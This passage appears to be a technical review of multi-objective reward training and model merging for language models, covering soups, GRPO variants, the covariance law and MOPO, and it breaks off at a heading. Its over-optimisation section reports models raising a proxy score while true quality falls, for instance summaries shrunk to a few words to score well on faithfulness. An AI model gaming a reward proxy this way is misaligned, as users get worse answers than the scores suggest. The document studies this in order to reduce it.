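In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train every model they average on a mix of rewards. Each model's main reward has a weight of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and the other rewards share the rest equally. To choose among the three settings, they train models for 20% of the usual steps and compare the resulting fronts. They then calculate the mixing coefficients that make the models' reward weights average to the user's.

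They illustrate the method with a model that has only two parameters, x and y, and two rewards:

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The experts are at (1, 1) and (3, −1), so their midpoint is (2, 0), but a user with equal reward weights wants (2, −0.6). If one model is instead trained with reward weights (0.6, 0.4) and the other with (0.4, 0.6), their midpoint is about (2, −0.58).

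The table extends the example to a user who cares about the lower of the two rewards. Scores closer to zero are better, and the best soup may differ between the columns.

| Model | Equal-weight sum | Lower of the two rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the experts | −3.500 | −5.000 |
| Best soup of the experts | −2.857 | −3.002 |
| Best soup of the mixed-reward models | −2.600 | −2.756 |
| Best possible model | −2.600 | −2.706 |

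For the equal-weight user, the midpoint falls short by 0.9, but searching over λ reduces the shortfall to about 0.26. Most of the shortfall in this example therefore comes from setting the mixing coefficients equal to the reward weights. Training on mixed rewards removes almost all of the remaining shortfall.

The user who cares about the lower reward still loses 0.05 with the mixed-reward models. This user's best model corresponds to reward weights of about 0.61 and 0.39, just outside the range between the two training mixtures. A developer can't read these weights from a non-linear utility in advance, so they could choose mixtures that are too close together.

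Going outside that range requires a negative mixing coefficient. If the two models train on reward weights of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), a user who wants only the first reward needs mixing coefficients of 4/3 and −1/3. The connectivity condition covers only non-negative coefficients, so it does not apply to the resulting model.

Using LLaMA-2 7B, Xie and colleagues compared their method with ordinary soups and with multi-objective decoding, which combines the experts' predictions. The table shows hypervolume, where higher is better.

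| Pair of rewards | Ordinary soups | Multi-objective decoding | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness and general preference, for summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

In question answering with the smaller T5-large model, Bone Soups raised hypervolume from 0.28 to 0.35 for factuality and relevance, from 0.82 to 0.86 for completeness and relevance, and from 0.17 to 0.20 for factuality and completeness. The gains depended on both the mixed-reward models and the choice of λ. Keeping those models but setting λ equal to the user's weights gave worse results than ordinary soups on factuality and completeness, and only slightly better results on the other two pairs.

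Some of these gains may not come from the choice of models, because Xie and colleagues also move each merged model 10% to 50% further from the reference model. For a policy stored as a table, this is equivalent to dividing the KL penalty strength by 1.1 to 1.5, which would raise the rewards on its own. If the ordinary soups did not get the same adjustment, the comparison overstates the benefit of mixed rewards.

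The study used reward models and GPT-based judgements, with no human evaluation, and treated every user's preference as a weighted sum. A larger hypervolume should still help many users whose utility rises with the average rewards, because it makes more combinations of average rewards available.

### Experts with serious weaknesses

Suppose each of two experts averages 8 on its own reward and 4 on the other. Connectivity guarantees that the midpoint of their weights averages at least 6 on both rewards. If a more specialised pair averages 9 and 1 instead, the guarantee falls to 5, which is worse for a user who wants balance. A user who puts a weight of 0.9 on the first reward and 0.1 on the second would still prefer the specialised pair, because its first expert scores 8.2 under those weights, compared with 7.6 for the first expert in the other pair.

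Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, found this pattern in language models. They chose two pairs of rewards that tend to conflict: helpfulness and harmlessness in dialogue, and overall quality and factual consistency in summaries. Soups of experts trained with online direct preference optimisation (DPO) reached the highest scores on each separate reward. But their compromises between the two rewards were worse than those of a single jointly trained model, which the researchers attribute to how poorly each expert did on the other reward.

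The joint method, MO-ODPO, trains one model to follow reward weights written in the prompt. For each training prompt, it picks weights at random, generates two answers, and scores both on every reward. The answer with the higher weighted sum is preferred. The DPO update then makes that answer more likely relative to the other, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. After training, the operator adjusts the balance between rewards by changing the weights in the prompt.

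The researchers tested two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model with eleven settings of the weights. Except for the online-DPO soups, the joint model's front dominated those of all the other methods, including ordinary rewarded soups made from experts trained with reinforcement learning. A large language model acting as judge also preferred the joint model to each alternative.

The joint model trained for two passes through the data and each of the two experts for one, so total training was about equal and does not explain the soups' disadvantage. The joint method is still linear because it picks the preferred answer by a weighted sum. It can give a balanced user better average rewards without prioritizing answers that satisfy both goals.

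An uneven expert doesn't always make a soup worse, as the "cafe" image expert showed. In captioning, however, Rame and colleagues left the failed CIDEr expert out of their five-network average, so the average succeeded partly because they had checked the experts first. A user with a minimum requirement has even more reason to check each expert on every reward, including those it wasn't trained on.

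### When combining predictions does better

Shi and colleagues compared multi-objective decoding with soups on LLaMA-2 7B, using rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. With the three rewards weighted equally, decoding achieved a 12.8% higher overall reward than soups. With only harmlessness and humour, however, decoding did worse than weighted-sum training.

The percentage is hard to interpret because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. For example, adding 1 to every score would turn a 12.8% increase, from 1 to 1.128, into a 6.4% increase. The ranking wouldn't change, so decoding would still score higher on this weighted sum, but the percentage doesn't measure how much better users would find the answers.

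Shi and colleagues also set the soup's mixing coefficients equal to the user's reward weights, which they acknowledge can be suboptimal. Searching over λ could therefore remove some of the 12.8%. In Xie and colleagues' later comparison of whole fronts, decoding and ordinary soups performed almost equally well, with soups slightly ahead on helpfulness and humour. The advantage of decoding seems to depend on the models and on how researchers choose the coefficients.

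### Safety after merging

The safety results in these comparisons are mostly average scores. Shi and colleagues compared ways of combining two versions of Alpaca-7B, one trained on judgements of which answer was better and the other on judgements of which was safer. Combining the models' predictions during decoding generally gave a better Pareto front than interpolating their weights, under four penalties for moving away from the reference model. This result doesn't show how often either method produced a dangerous answer.

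A small average loss in safety can make a model unacceptable to a user with a safety threshold. Suppose an expert gives unsafe answers to 0.02% of prompts, and a soup does so for 0.10%. The share of safe answers falls by only 0.08 percentage points, and a similarly small gain in helpfulness could offset that in an equally weighted sum. But over a million prompts, the number of unsafe answers rises from 200 to 1,000. A user who allows at most 500 would have to reject the soup, however helpful it is.

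If connectivity holds for the share of safe answers, every soup meets this operator's minimum when every expert does, because an average of numbers above the minimum is also above it. If one expert fails, the guarantee covers only some mixtures. For example, if the experts' unsafe rates are 0.1% and 5%, the safer expert needs a coefficient of at least about 0.82 to guarantee a rate of 1% or less. A soup with a smaller coefficient might still pass, but the operator would have to test it. Including safety in every expert's training, as Bone Soups does when safety is one of the rewards, could help by making the least safe expert safer.

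Changing the coefficients may also fail to move safety in the intended direction. Xie and colleagues scored each method's controllability, meaning how well it followed the user's weights. For helpfulness and harmlessness, ordinary soups scored 0.84, while decoding and Bone Soups scored 1.00. An operator who gives the safety expert more weight should therefore measure safety again rather than assume it has improved.

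Large negative coefficients are riskier still. In one test, Shi and colleagues gave the two Alpaca experts coefficients of 5 and −4 to make the combined model less safe. Decoding produced harmful but fluent text, while the soup repeated the word "Start". Interpolation can therefore fail when the coefficients are far outside the usual range, though this test doesn't show that the negative coefficients in Bone Soups are unsafe, since those can be much smaller.

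Another experiment by Shi and colleagues shows how the choice of model depends on the threshold. They combined a coding model with two larger models during decoding, one trained for safety and one for general answer quality. The coding model scored 41.7 on a coding test and gave toxic responses 5% of the time on a toxicity test. The safety model scored 26.2 on coding and had a toxicity rate of 0%. An equal mix of all three scored 22.0 with 0.01% toxicity, and a mix with a weight of 0.75 on the coding model scored 45.1 with 0.58% toxicity.

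An operator who requires a coding score of at least 40 and toxicity below 1% should choose the second mix, since none of the separate models qualifies. One who requires a coding score of at least 25 and toxicity below 0.1% should use the safety model alone, because both mixes fail. Whether mixing helps therefore depends on the user's limits, which an average reward does not include. The researchers could not have averaged the weights of these models, which differ in size, but the same is true of weight-averaged models.

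## When does training on a weighted sum harm the true objective?

A small amount of weighted-sum training worsens performance on a goal when answers with higher training scores tend to do worse on that goal. This can happen from the first step, or only after training has changed which answers the model usually gives. In recent experiments, fixed weights often made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate, and how much accuracy fell depended on the model. Adjusting the weights during training reduces some of these losses, but it does little for a user who needs every answer to satisfy both goals, and it can't correct a proxy that no longer tracks what the user wants.

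### The covariance law

Consider one small training step from the current policy π, with a KL penalty of strength 1/η for moving away from it. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

π⁺(y|x) = π(y|x) · exp(η s(x, y)) / Z(x)

where s is the training score, η is the step size and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. When η is small, exp(ηs) is close to 1 + ηs, and Z(x) is close to 1 + η s̄(x), where s̄(x) is the average score for the prompt. Therefore

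π⁺(y|x) ≈ π(y|x) · (1 + η(s(x, y) − s̄(x)))

Answers that score above average become more likely, and answers that score below average become less likely. Multiplying both sides by a reward r and adding up over all answers gives

change in average r ≈ η · Cov(r, s)

The covariance of r and s is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. The formula uses each prompt's covariance, averaged over prompts. Lu and Jiang prove this result, which they call the local covariance law, with an error of order η².

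Their proof needs r to be bounded, but it never uses the fact that r is one of the rewards in the sum. The law therefore extends to any bounded per-answer utility u, such as the lower of an answer's two scores, and to a quality that no proxy measures. Lu and Jiang state it only for the training objectives. When s is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per proxy:

Cov(u, s) = μ₁Cov(u, r₁) + … + μ_N Cov(u, r_N)

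If the utility has a negative covariance with every proxy, a small training step lowers the utility for any choice of reward weights. If at least one covariance is positive, there are weights for which a small step raises the utility.

For a smooth utility of average rewards, the change in utility is η times the sum of each slope ∂u/∂R_k multiplied by Cov(r_k, s). When the reward weights are proportional to the current slopes, this sum is proportional to the variance of s, which is never negative. With other weights, the sum can be negative, and training then lowers the utility. If a user cares about the lower of two averages, training helps only when s has a positive covariance with the reward whose average is currently lower.

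### The three answers again

In the earlier example, the reference model gives three answers equally often, with proxy scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the user values each answer by its lower score. With equal reward weights, the product of utility and weighted score averages 0.053. The product of their separate averages is 0.133 × 0.467, or 0.062, so the covariance is about −0.009. If the third answer scores 0.6 on both proxies instead, the covariance is about +0.013.

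For the penalty used earlier, β = 0.1, the matching step size is 10. The law then predicts changes in utility of −0.089 and +0.133, while the exact changes are −0.071 and +0.146. The predicted signs are right, but the sizes are inaccurate because the step is so large. When the third answer scores 0.4, the utility's covariance with each proxy is also −0.009, which is why no choice of weights helped this user.

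### Why a goal can rise and then fall

The covariance depends on which answers the model currently gives, so its sign can change during training. Suppose a maths prompt has three possible answers, and the developer gives accuracy a weight of 0.4 and brevity a weight of 0.6:

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Training score | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
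| Full correct solution | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Short guess | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.01 |

At first, the main alternative to the correct solution is the long wrong answer. Accuracy has a covariance of +0.097 with the training score and rises from 0.49 to 0.88 as the penalty strength β falls to 0.13. By then the long wrong answer has almost disappeared, and the main alternative is the short guess, which scores higher than the correct solution. Accuracy therefore falls as β decreases further, to 0.47 at β = 0.05 and 0.06 at β = 0.03. Many small steps, each penalised only for moving away from the previous policy, follow the same path.

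A positive covariance at the start therefore doesn't guarantee that a goal will benefit from a long training run. Lu and Jiang add that putting more weight on an easy goal can make the covariance negative for a harder one if the two rewards are negatively correlated among the model's current answers.

### How often do goals interfere?

Lu and Jiang tested nine established ways of combining goals. Five combine the rewards, for example with fixed equal weights, dynamic weights or the smooth Tchebycheff rule. The other four calculate a gradient for each goal and combine the gradients.

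Their main test used MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with three rewards, each either 0 or 1. Accuracy required the correct final answer, and clarity required a marked final answer with visible steps. Conciseness required fewer tokens than the average of all training answers so far, so the target tightened as answers became shorter. The researchers counted interference when one goal's score fell from its peak by more than the noise level and more than 15% of its range while another goal's score improved.

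They tested ten methods, including their own, COVER, on three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs and always harmed accuracy. Eighteen of those runs used the two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model from Alibaba. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, eight methods improved all three goals, one failed to learn, and only fixed weights caused interference.

Whether this counts as harm depends on which checkpoint the final model is compared with. With fixed weights, the base version of Qwen2.5 went from 2% accuracy to a peak of about 50%, then fell to 36%. A developer who kept the best checkpoint could avoid most of the drop. But the instruction-tuned version started at 48% and ended between 38% and 46% under every method except the one that barely changed the model.

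Fixed weights also left some goals below their starting level on other tasks. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B, while Qwen3-8B again improved on all three goals.

Lu and Jiang trained the base Qwen2.5 model on accuracy alone to check whether the training algorithm was simply unstable. Its accuracy ended at 53.5%, 5.9 percentage points below its peak. When the model was trained on all three goals, accuracy fell 14.1 points from its peak, so most of the loss came from combining the goals. The gradients for different goals rarely pointed in opposite directions, so the loss was hard to predict from them.

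### What the law leaves unexplained

The covariances matched some of these results. On IFEval, a test of instructions with checkable requirements, the helpfulness reward had a negative covariance with the training score on 42% of prompts. Apart from conciseness, which started at its maximum, helpfulness was the only goal that declined. But its mean covariance was slightly positive, and its decline of 0.04 was only a little larger than the spread between runs.

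Other results do not fit the law. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, yet accuracy fell well below its peak. The MBPP pass rate declined from the first evaluation even though its average covariance was positive. Lu and Jiang say such mismatches arise because the law describes only one update. That explanation seems incomplete for MBPP, since a series of small steps with positive covariance should add up to an increase. The law also assumes that training can change each answer's probability separately, but a network's parameters affect many answers at once. In addition, the researchers measured covariance on training prompts and the declines on test prompts.

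### Can a covariance target prevent the loss?

COVER starts with fixed weights and tracks the covariance between each reward and the quantity that drives the policy update. When a running average of this covariance falls below a chosen target, COVER raises that reward's weight in proportion to the shortfall. It never lowers a weight directly, but raising one reduces the others' shares.

In tests on the base Qwen2.5 model, an accuracy target of 0.40 raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced the drop from the peak (0.149 to 0.101), but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. A target of 0.15 gave no improvement, with a drop of 0.165.

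The larger targets were so high that the measured covariance never reached them. COVER therefore raised the accuracy weight at every step, from 33% to 74% of the total. Comparing COVER with a fixed schedule of the same increases would show whether monitoring the covariance matters. On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with weights fixed at their averages from the COVER run. COVER scored higher on following constraints, 0.714 against 0.676, but lower on helpfulness, 0.729 against 0.764.

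The method also does not reliably distinguish a neglected goal from one that has already been met. In a safety test, the model scored 0.999 for harmlessness on a toxicity classifier before training began. Because the score barely varied, the covariance stayed near zero, and COVER increased the harmlessness weight at every step until it made up about 70% of the total. This did little damage in that test, but it gave most of the weight to a reward that could hardly improve.

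### Why do models respond differently?

Lu and Jiang propose that training gets stuck more easily on some models. They look for conditions under which the average score V satisfies

½‖∇V‖² ≥ κ(V* − V)

where V* is the best possible average score and ‖∇V‖ is the size of the gradient. If κ is positive, the gradient can vanish only at the best score, so training can't stall at a worse one. Their formula gives a larger κ when the model already assigns a high probability to the best answer, when that answer has a high score, and when the gradient contributions of its tokens reinforce one another. With a small κ, they suggest, training could stall at a solution that satisfies only the easy goals.

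The formula has a problem, though: under the theorem's own assumptions, κ cannot be positive. It would be positive only if

p*/(1 − p*) · s* · γ > 2Bσ_max

where p* is the best answer's probability, s* is its score, B is a bound on all scores, and σ_max is the largest singular value of the matrix that relates parameters to logits. For an answer of L tokens, γ is at most about √L · ε · σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest singular value. The number ε comes from the assumption that no token has a probability above 1 − ε. That assumption limits p* to (1 − ε)^L, so the odds p*/(1 − p*) are at most 1/(Lε). Since s* is at most B, the left side is at most about Bσ_min/√L, which is always less than 2Bσ_max.

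With a negative κ, the inequality holds for any function, so it gives no information about stalling. Lu and Jiang also note that the token-level terms require too much computation for modern models, and they treat the theorem mainly as an explanatory framework. The experiments clearly show a difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but its cause remains unknown.

### Why nominal weights can mislead

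A reward's influence depends on its variance as well as its weight. If the rewards are uncorrelated, Cov(r_k, s) equals μ_k times the variance of r_k. Suppose two such rewards have the same weight but standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. A small step raises the first reward 100 times as much as the second, or ten times as much when each increase is divided by that reward's standard deviation.

Many current systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which partly changes this balance. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and adds up each answer's weighted rewards. It then subtracts the group's mean total from each answer's total and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer.

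*SAW* (He, Bi et al., 2026) shows how a nearly saturated reward, which almost every answer already earns in full, can hide progress on a harder one. In its example, four answers all score close to 1 on the first reward, with random differences of about 0.03. One answer has just begun to make progress on the second reward, scoring 0.04 while the others score zero, which puts it 0.03 above the group average. If it is also 0.03 below average on the first reward, the two differences cancel and its advantage is zero. Another answer, which scored higher on the first reward only by chance, gets the group's highest advantage, 1.63.

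GDPO, introduced in early 2026, standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them, so that no reward dominates because of its numerical scale. But this also gives a saturated reward with tiny differences the same spread as a reward with large, meaningful ones. In effect, GDPO divides each weight by that reward's standard deviation in the group. Those deviations vary between prompts and over time, so GDPO doesn't optimise any fixed weighted sum, even if the user's true preference is one.

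### Changing the weights during training

Lu and colleagues proposed two methods of dynamic reward weighting. The first uses gradients to shift weight toward the goals whose learning contributes most to overall improvement. The second keeps the weights in the same proportions and multiplies the weighted score by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which grows when the latest model adds to the best trade-offs found so far.

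In a test on Qwen3-8B with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, this second form raised accuracy from 78.9% to 80.5% when the weights favoured accuracy, and answers became slightly shorter and clearer. With balanced weights, accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8%. The paper also reports gains with GRPO, such as a rise from 83.2% to 85.0%. However, GRPO's usual standardisation removes any factor shared by all the scores in a group. If the researchers used this standardisation, the differences in their GRPO runs would have to come from chance.

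In the later interference study, dynamic weights did no better than fixed ones on the base Qwen2.5 model, with final accuracies of 0.361 and 0.359.

Several 2026 methods modify GRPO or GDPO more directly:

- SAW gives each reward a weight proportional to its standard deviation divided by its mean, so a reward loses influence once most answers earn it. On tool-calling tasks, where a model must choose and use software functions, it raised accuracy by between 0.1 and 1.0 percentage points.
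- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, discard answers that are above average on one reward and below average on another. A softer version discards only those whose advantages mostly cancel out. On a two-reward tool-calling task, the strict version beat the best baseline by 1.3 to 1.7 points, but results varied between runs by about as much or more.
- SA-MRPO, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, multiplies each reward's standardised advantage by (1 − saturation)^γ. Saturation is the reward's current average as a fraction of its possible range, and γ controls the strength of the discount.

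Wang, Chen and colleagues compared these methods and DVAO, which sets weights according to reward variance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with rewards for correctness and brevity. Accuracy is the average over four maths benchmarks.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO on the weighted sum | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
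| GD2PO | 39.5% | 478 |
| DVAO | 40.0% | 508 |
| SAW | 47.4% | 855 |
| SA-MRPO, γ = 0.75 | 49.9% | 856 |

Plain weighted-sum training lost 14.6 percentage points of accuracy. GDPO was both more accurate and much briefer, so shortening the answers didn't require that loss. Weighted-sum training had therefore stopped at a solution off the Pareto front, rather than at the wrong point on it. SA-MRPO's lead over SAW is less certain because the methods had only two or three training runs each, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.7 points.

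*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a separate gradient for each reward. When two gradients point in broadly compatible directions, ORPG reduces the influence of the larger one. When they conflict, it removes the conflicting part from both, or only from the less important goal's gradient if the user prioritises one goal. Across five maths benchmarks, ORPG averaged 66.7% accuracy with 2,554 tokens per answer, compared with 60.7% and 1,568 tokens for GRPO. Part of the accuracy gain may come from a different design choice. ORPG applies its length advantage only among correct answers, so a wrong answer gains nothing by being short.

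### Which users benefit from adaptive weights?

SA-MRPO suits a user who values further gains in a reward less as that reward rises. Let R_k be the average of reward k. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the method's discount (1 − R_k)^γ is the slope of the concave function −(1 − R_k)^(γ+1)/(γ+1). Apart from the standardisation, SA-MRPO therefore acts like training on a non-linear utility of the average rewards, using a weighted sum whose weights are recalculated at every step to match the utility's slope.

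A user with a strict safety requirement may want the opposite. Suppose 99.9% of answers are already safe. With γ = 0.75, SA-MRPO multiplies the safety weight by about 0.006, less than a hundredth of the factor for a goal the model achieves half the time. But this user may care precisely about the remaining 0.1%. GDPO handles that case better because it gives a single unsafe answer in a group of sixteen a safety advantage of −3.9.

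Noise can also distort the saturation measure. If a faulty checker rejects many good answers, the average reward never approaches its maximum, and the method keeps giving that reward a large weight. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be possible to close the gap to the maximum, and report that their method is sensitive to corrupted rewards.

None of these methods solves the problem in the three-answer example. When each answer appears once in a group, the two rewards have the same mean, spread and saturation, so GDPO, SAW and SA-MRPO all keep equal weights and discourage the balanced answer that scores 0.4 on both. ORPG also discourages it when the policy is stored as a table. GD2PO discards the two specialised answers because their rewards disagree, but it keeps the balanced answer and discourages it because it is below average on both rewards. These methods all compare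 answers one reward at a time and then combine the comparisons, so they cannot credit an answer for meeting both goals at once.

### When the proxy itself is wrong

So far, the losses have mostly come from how training balances the rewards. A separate problem, over-optimisation, occurs when training keeps raising a proxy after it has stopped being a good guide to the true objective. The covariance law gives a simple account of it. Write a proxy as r = u + e, where u is the true utility and e is the proxy's error. Then

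Cov(u, r) = Var(u) + Cov(u, e)

Early in training, answers differ widely in quality, so Var(u) is large. As training removes poor answers, Var(u) shrinks, and more of the remaining variation in the proxy comes from its errors. If the answers that the proxy overrates are also worse for the user, Cov(u, e) is negative and can eventually exceed Var(u) in magnitude. From that point, further training raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

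Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) described *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* as the first study of over-optimisation in rewards built from several models. They found that correlation between the component rewards strongly affects where the turning points lie. This may be because correlated proxies share errors, which add up in the weighted sum instead of cancelling.

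Their remedy was to train under constraints that keep each reward within the range where it is a useful proxy. The reward weights are Lagrange multipliers, which rise or fall depending on whether each constraint is satisfied. The method can therefore stop pushing one proxy while continuing to improve another, which fixed weights cannot do. However, someone must measure the true objective to find where each proxy's useful range ends.

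Constraints can also fail in practice. Lu and Jiang tested a different Lagrangian method on IFEval, requiring a conciseness score of at least 0.85. It scored highest of all the methods on instruction following, but only 0.582 on conciseness.

Their summarisation test shows that a model can greatly improve a proxy score by leaving out content. Faithfulness measured how much of the model's summary matched a human-written one, so a few safe words could score well. With fixed weights, faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794 while the average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Only the coverage reward, which measured how much of the human summary the model reproduced, reflected the missing content. It fell from 0.241 to 0.054. COVER raised the coverage weight at every step but ended with almost the same coverage, 0.053.

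A user who cared about some other quality would have had no such warning. This makes the reported gains in helpfulness and safety from newer methods hard to interpret. ORPG raised average helpfulness from 5.11 to 5.59 and harmlessness from 6.41 to 6.90 compared with GRPO, but both scores come from the kind of learned reward models that also guided training. Liu and colleagues evaluated GD2PO with the same reward models they trained on, so both sets of scores show only how well the methods optimise their proxies.

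## Does optimising the non-linear objective directly do better?

Direct optimisation helps when the training objective matches the user's criterion and the scores have a meaningful zero. For a utility of average scores, the methods that work in effect search for good reward weights, so optimising weighted sums and mixing the resulting policies can reach the same results. For a per-answer utility, training on a transformed score can produce policies that optimising any weighted sum of the original scores would not. Few comparisons have been published, and in the most striking one, the policies are trained for one kind of objective and evaluated on the other.

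### What preference data leave open

Xiong and Singh point out that human comparisons determine each reward only up to an arbitrary constant c_k(x) for each prompt x. In a weighted sum, these constants add the same total, μ₁c₁(x) + … + μ_N c_N(x), to the score of every answer to that prompt, so the best policy does not change.

Non-linear rules lack this protection. The table compares two answers before and after adding 3 to both answers' scores on the first reward. Each cell gives the first answer's value, then the second's.

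| Scores of the two answers | Mean | Product | Lower score | p-norm at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) and (2.4, 2.4) | 2.5, 2.4 | 4, 5.76 | 1, 2.4 | 2.25, 2.40 |
| (4, 4) and (5.4, 2.4) | 4.0, 3.9 | 16, 12.96 | 4, 2.4 | 4.00, 3.75 |

The mean ranks the first answer higher in both rows, but the other three rules rank the second answer higher in the top row and the first answer higher in the bottom row. Both rows fit the same human comparisons.

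The weighted sum's ranking is robust only to shifts in a reward's scores. Doubling every score on one reward can change which answer has the higher weighted sum, but it doesn't change the ranking by product.

The two kinds of non-linear utility need different amounts of extra information. For a utility of averages, the unknown constants for thousands of prompts combine into a single unknown number per proxy, because they shift every policy's average by the same amount. It is therefore enough to fix the average score of one baseline policy, as Xiong and Singh do. A per-answer utility needs a reference level for every prompt. Suppose a reward model scores all answers to one medical question very low for helpfulness. If the utility is the lower of the helpfulness and safety scores, safety would then have no effect on that question, because helpfulness would always be lower.

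### Reaching a non-linear target through weighted sums

Xiong and Singh's method, MOPO, breaks a non-linear problem into a series of weighted-sum problems. The user's utility is the p-norm of the average rewards, with the KL penalty subtracted from each average. The method works as follows:

1. Choose the importance weights α, the exponent p and a level c. The target set contains every list of averages whose p-norm is at least c. It is convex because p is at most one.
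2. Take the running average of the rewards earned by the policies found so far.
3. Find the point in the target set nearest to that running average, which mathematicians call its projection.
4. Subtract the running average from the projection. Scaled to add up to one, the differences are the next reward weights.
5. Find the best policy for those weights, include its rewards in the running average, and repeat from step 3.

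None of the weights can be negative, because raising a score never takes a point out of the target set.

Suppose p is ½, the two importance weights are equal, c is 4, and the running averages are 4 and 1. Their p-norm is 2.25, which is below c. The nearest point in the target set is about (5.35, 2.85), so the first average needs to rise by 1.35 and the second by 1.85. The next weighted sum therefore gives the first reward a weight of 0.42 and the second 0.58.

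A second example shows how the method handles flat stretches of the Pareto front, where fixed weights give no control over the result. Suppose two answers score (1, 0) and (0, 1), there is no KL penalty, and a user wants both averages to be at least 0.5. If the first policy always gives the first answer, the running averages are 1 and 0. The nearest acceptable point is (1, 0.5), so all the weight goes to the second reward, and the next policy always gives the second answer. Both running averages are now 0.5, which meets the target. The operator achieves these averages by choosing one of the two policies at random for each answer.

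The idea goes back to the approachability theorem that the statistician David Blackwell published in 1956. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) describes the original setting, a repeated game in which each round gives the player a list of rewards and an opponent may try to interfere. The player projects the average reward so far onto a convex target set and then plays to push the average toward it. The distance between the average and the set shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds.

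The argument is short when there is no opponent and some policy meets the target. Let D_t be the distance from the target set after t rounds. The best policy for the new weights lies at least as far in the chosen direction as the projection, because a policy inside the target set would. Adding its rewards to the running average therefore gives

t²D_t² ≤ (t − 1)²D_{t−1}² + B²

where B is the largest possible distance between a policy's rewards and a projection. Adding up these inequalities gives D_T ≤ B/√T. Guaranteeing a tenth of the distance therefore takes a hundred times as many rounds, although the method may converge faster in practice.

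A hundred full training runs would take a lot of compute. Xiong and Singh describe their practical version as nearly training-free once the developer has the best policy for each separate reward. For each new set of weights, the developer can combine those policies' predictions with the multi-objective decoding rule instead of training again. The rule's approximation errors carry over to MOPO. The theory also covers rewards that the developer is still estimating from comparisons. In that case, the total shortfall grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

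The framework extends to several groups of users who weight the rewards differently. Each group has its own target set, and the overlap of convex sets is also convex, so the method can aim for averages that satisfy every group. If the sets do not overlap, the developer has to decide how to trade one group's shortfall against another's.

The level c also matters. If no policy reaches the target, the policy closest to it may not maximise the utility. Consider a user who cares about the lower of two averages and must choose between a policy that averages 5 and 5 and one that averages 9 and 3. With a target of 6 on both rewards, the first policy is 1.41 away and the second is 3 away. With a target of 12, the distances are 9.90 and 9.49, so the method would choose the second policy, although its lower average is 3 rather than 5. When the target is very high, ranking policies by distance is similar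 to ranking them by an equal-weight sum.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) use the name MOPO for a different method, which maximises one primary objective subject to lower limits on the others. This suits a user who requires minimum average rewards.

### What do the MOPO comparisons establish?

Xiong and Singh tested p = 0.5 with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. They compared MOPO with ordinary soups, multi-objective decoding, and direct aggregation, which trains on the p-norm of each answer's scores. They measured the distance between each method's average rewards and the target set, so lower is better. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal importance weights, the results were:

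| Method | Distance to target |
|---|---|
| MOPO | 0.015 |
| Ordinary soup | 0.078 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.103 |
| Direct aggregation | 1.314 |

The gaps were narrower for harmlessness and humour.

Direct aggregation, the only method trained on a non-linear score, came last by a wide margin. However, it optimises a per-answer utility, while the distance depends on the average rewards. The three-answer example showed that the best policy for one of these criteria can be poor for the other. Direct aggregation's distance of 1.314 is therefore weak evidence that direct optimisation fails at its own objective. Testing that would require computing the p-norm of each answer's scores and averaging the results. Direct aggregation might come first by that measure, even with the same trained models.

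The formula for direct aggregation does not accept negative rewards, so the experiments replaced them with zero. An answer scoring 4 and −3 then has the same p-norm as one scoring 4 and −0.1, because both are treated as 4 and 0, which gives a p-norm of 1. Training therefore does not reward raising the second score from −3 to −0.1, although this would raise the average. Just above zero, the p-norm is very sensitive to changes in the score. Raising the second score from 0 to 0.01 increases the p-norm from 1 to about 1.10, ten times the change in the score, so small errors in the reward model can have a large effect on training. This is the constant-shift problem again, because the position of zero determines which scores are clipped and is partly arbitrary.

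MOPO's lead over soups is also hard to interpret, because the main text does not say how Xiong and Singh set the soups' mixing coefficients. If they set λ equal to the target's importance weights, they did not tune the soup, while MOPO adjusted its weights to minimise the same distance the table reports. Searching over λ, as the standard recipe does, might close much of the gap between 0.078 and 0.015, and the same applies to decoding. For a policy stored as a table, every policy MOPO visits is a soup of the experts, so the two methods could differ only in their choice of coefficients and in MOPO's ability to mix policies.

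### Raising the lowest average

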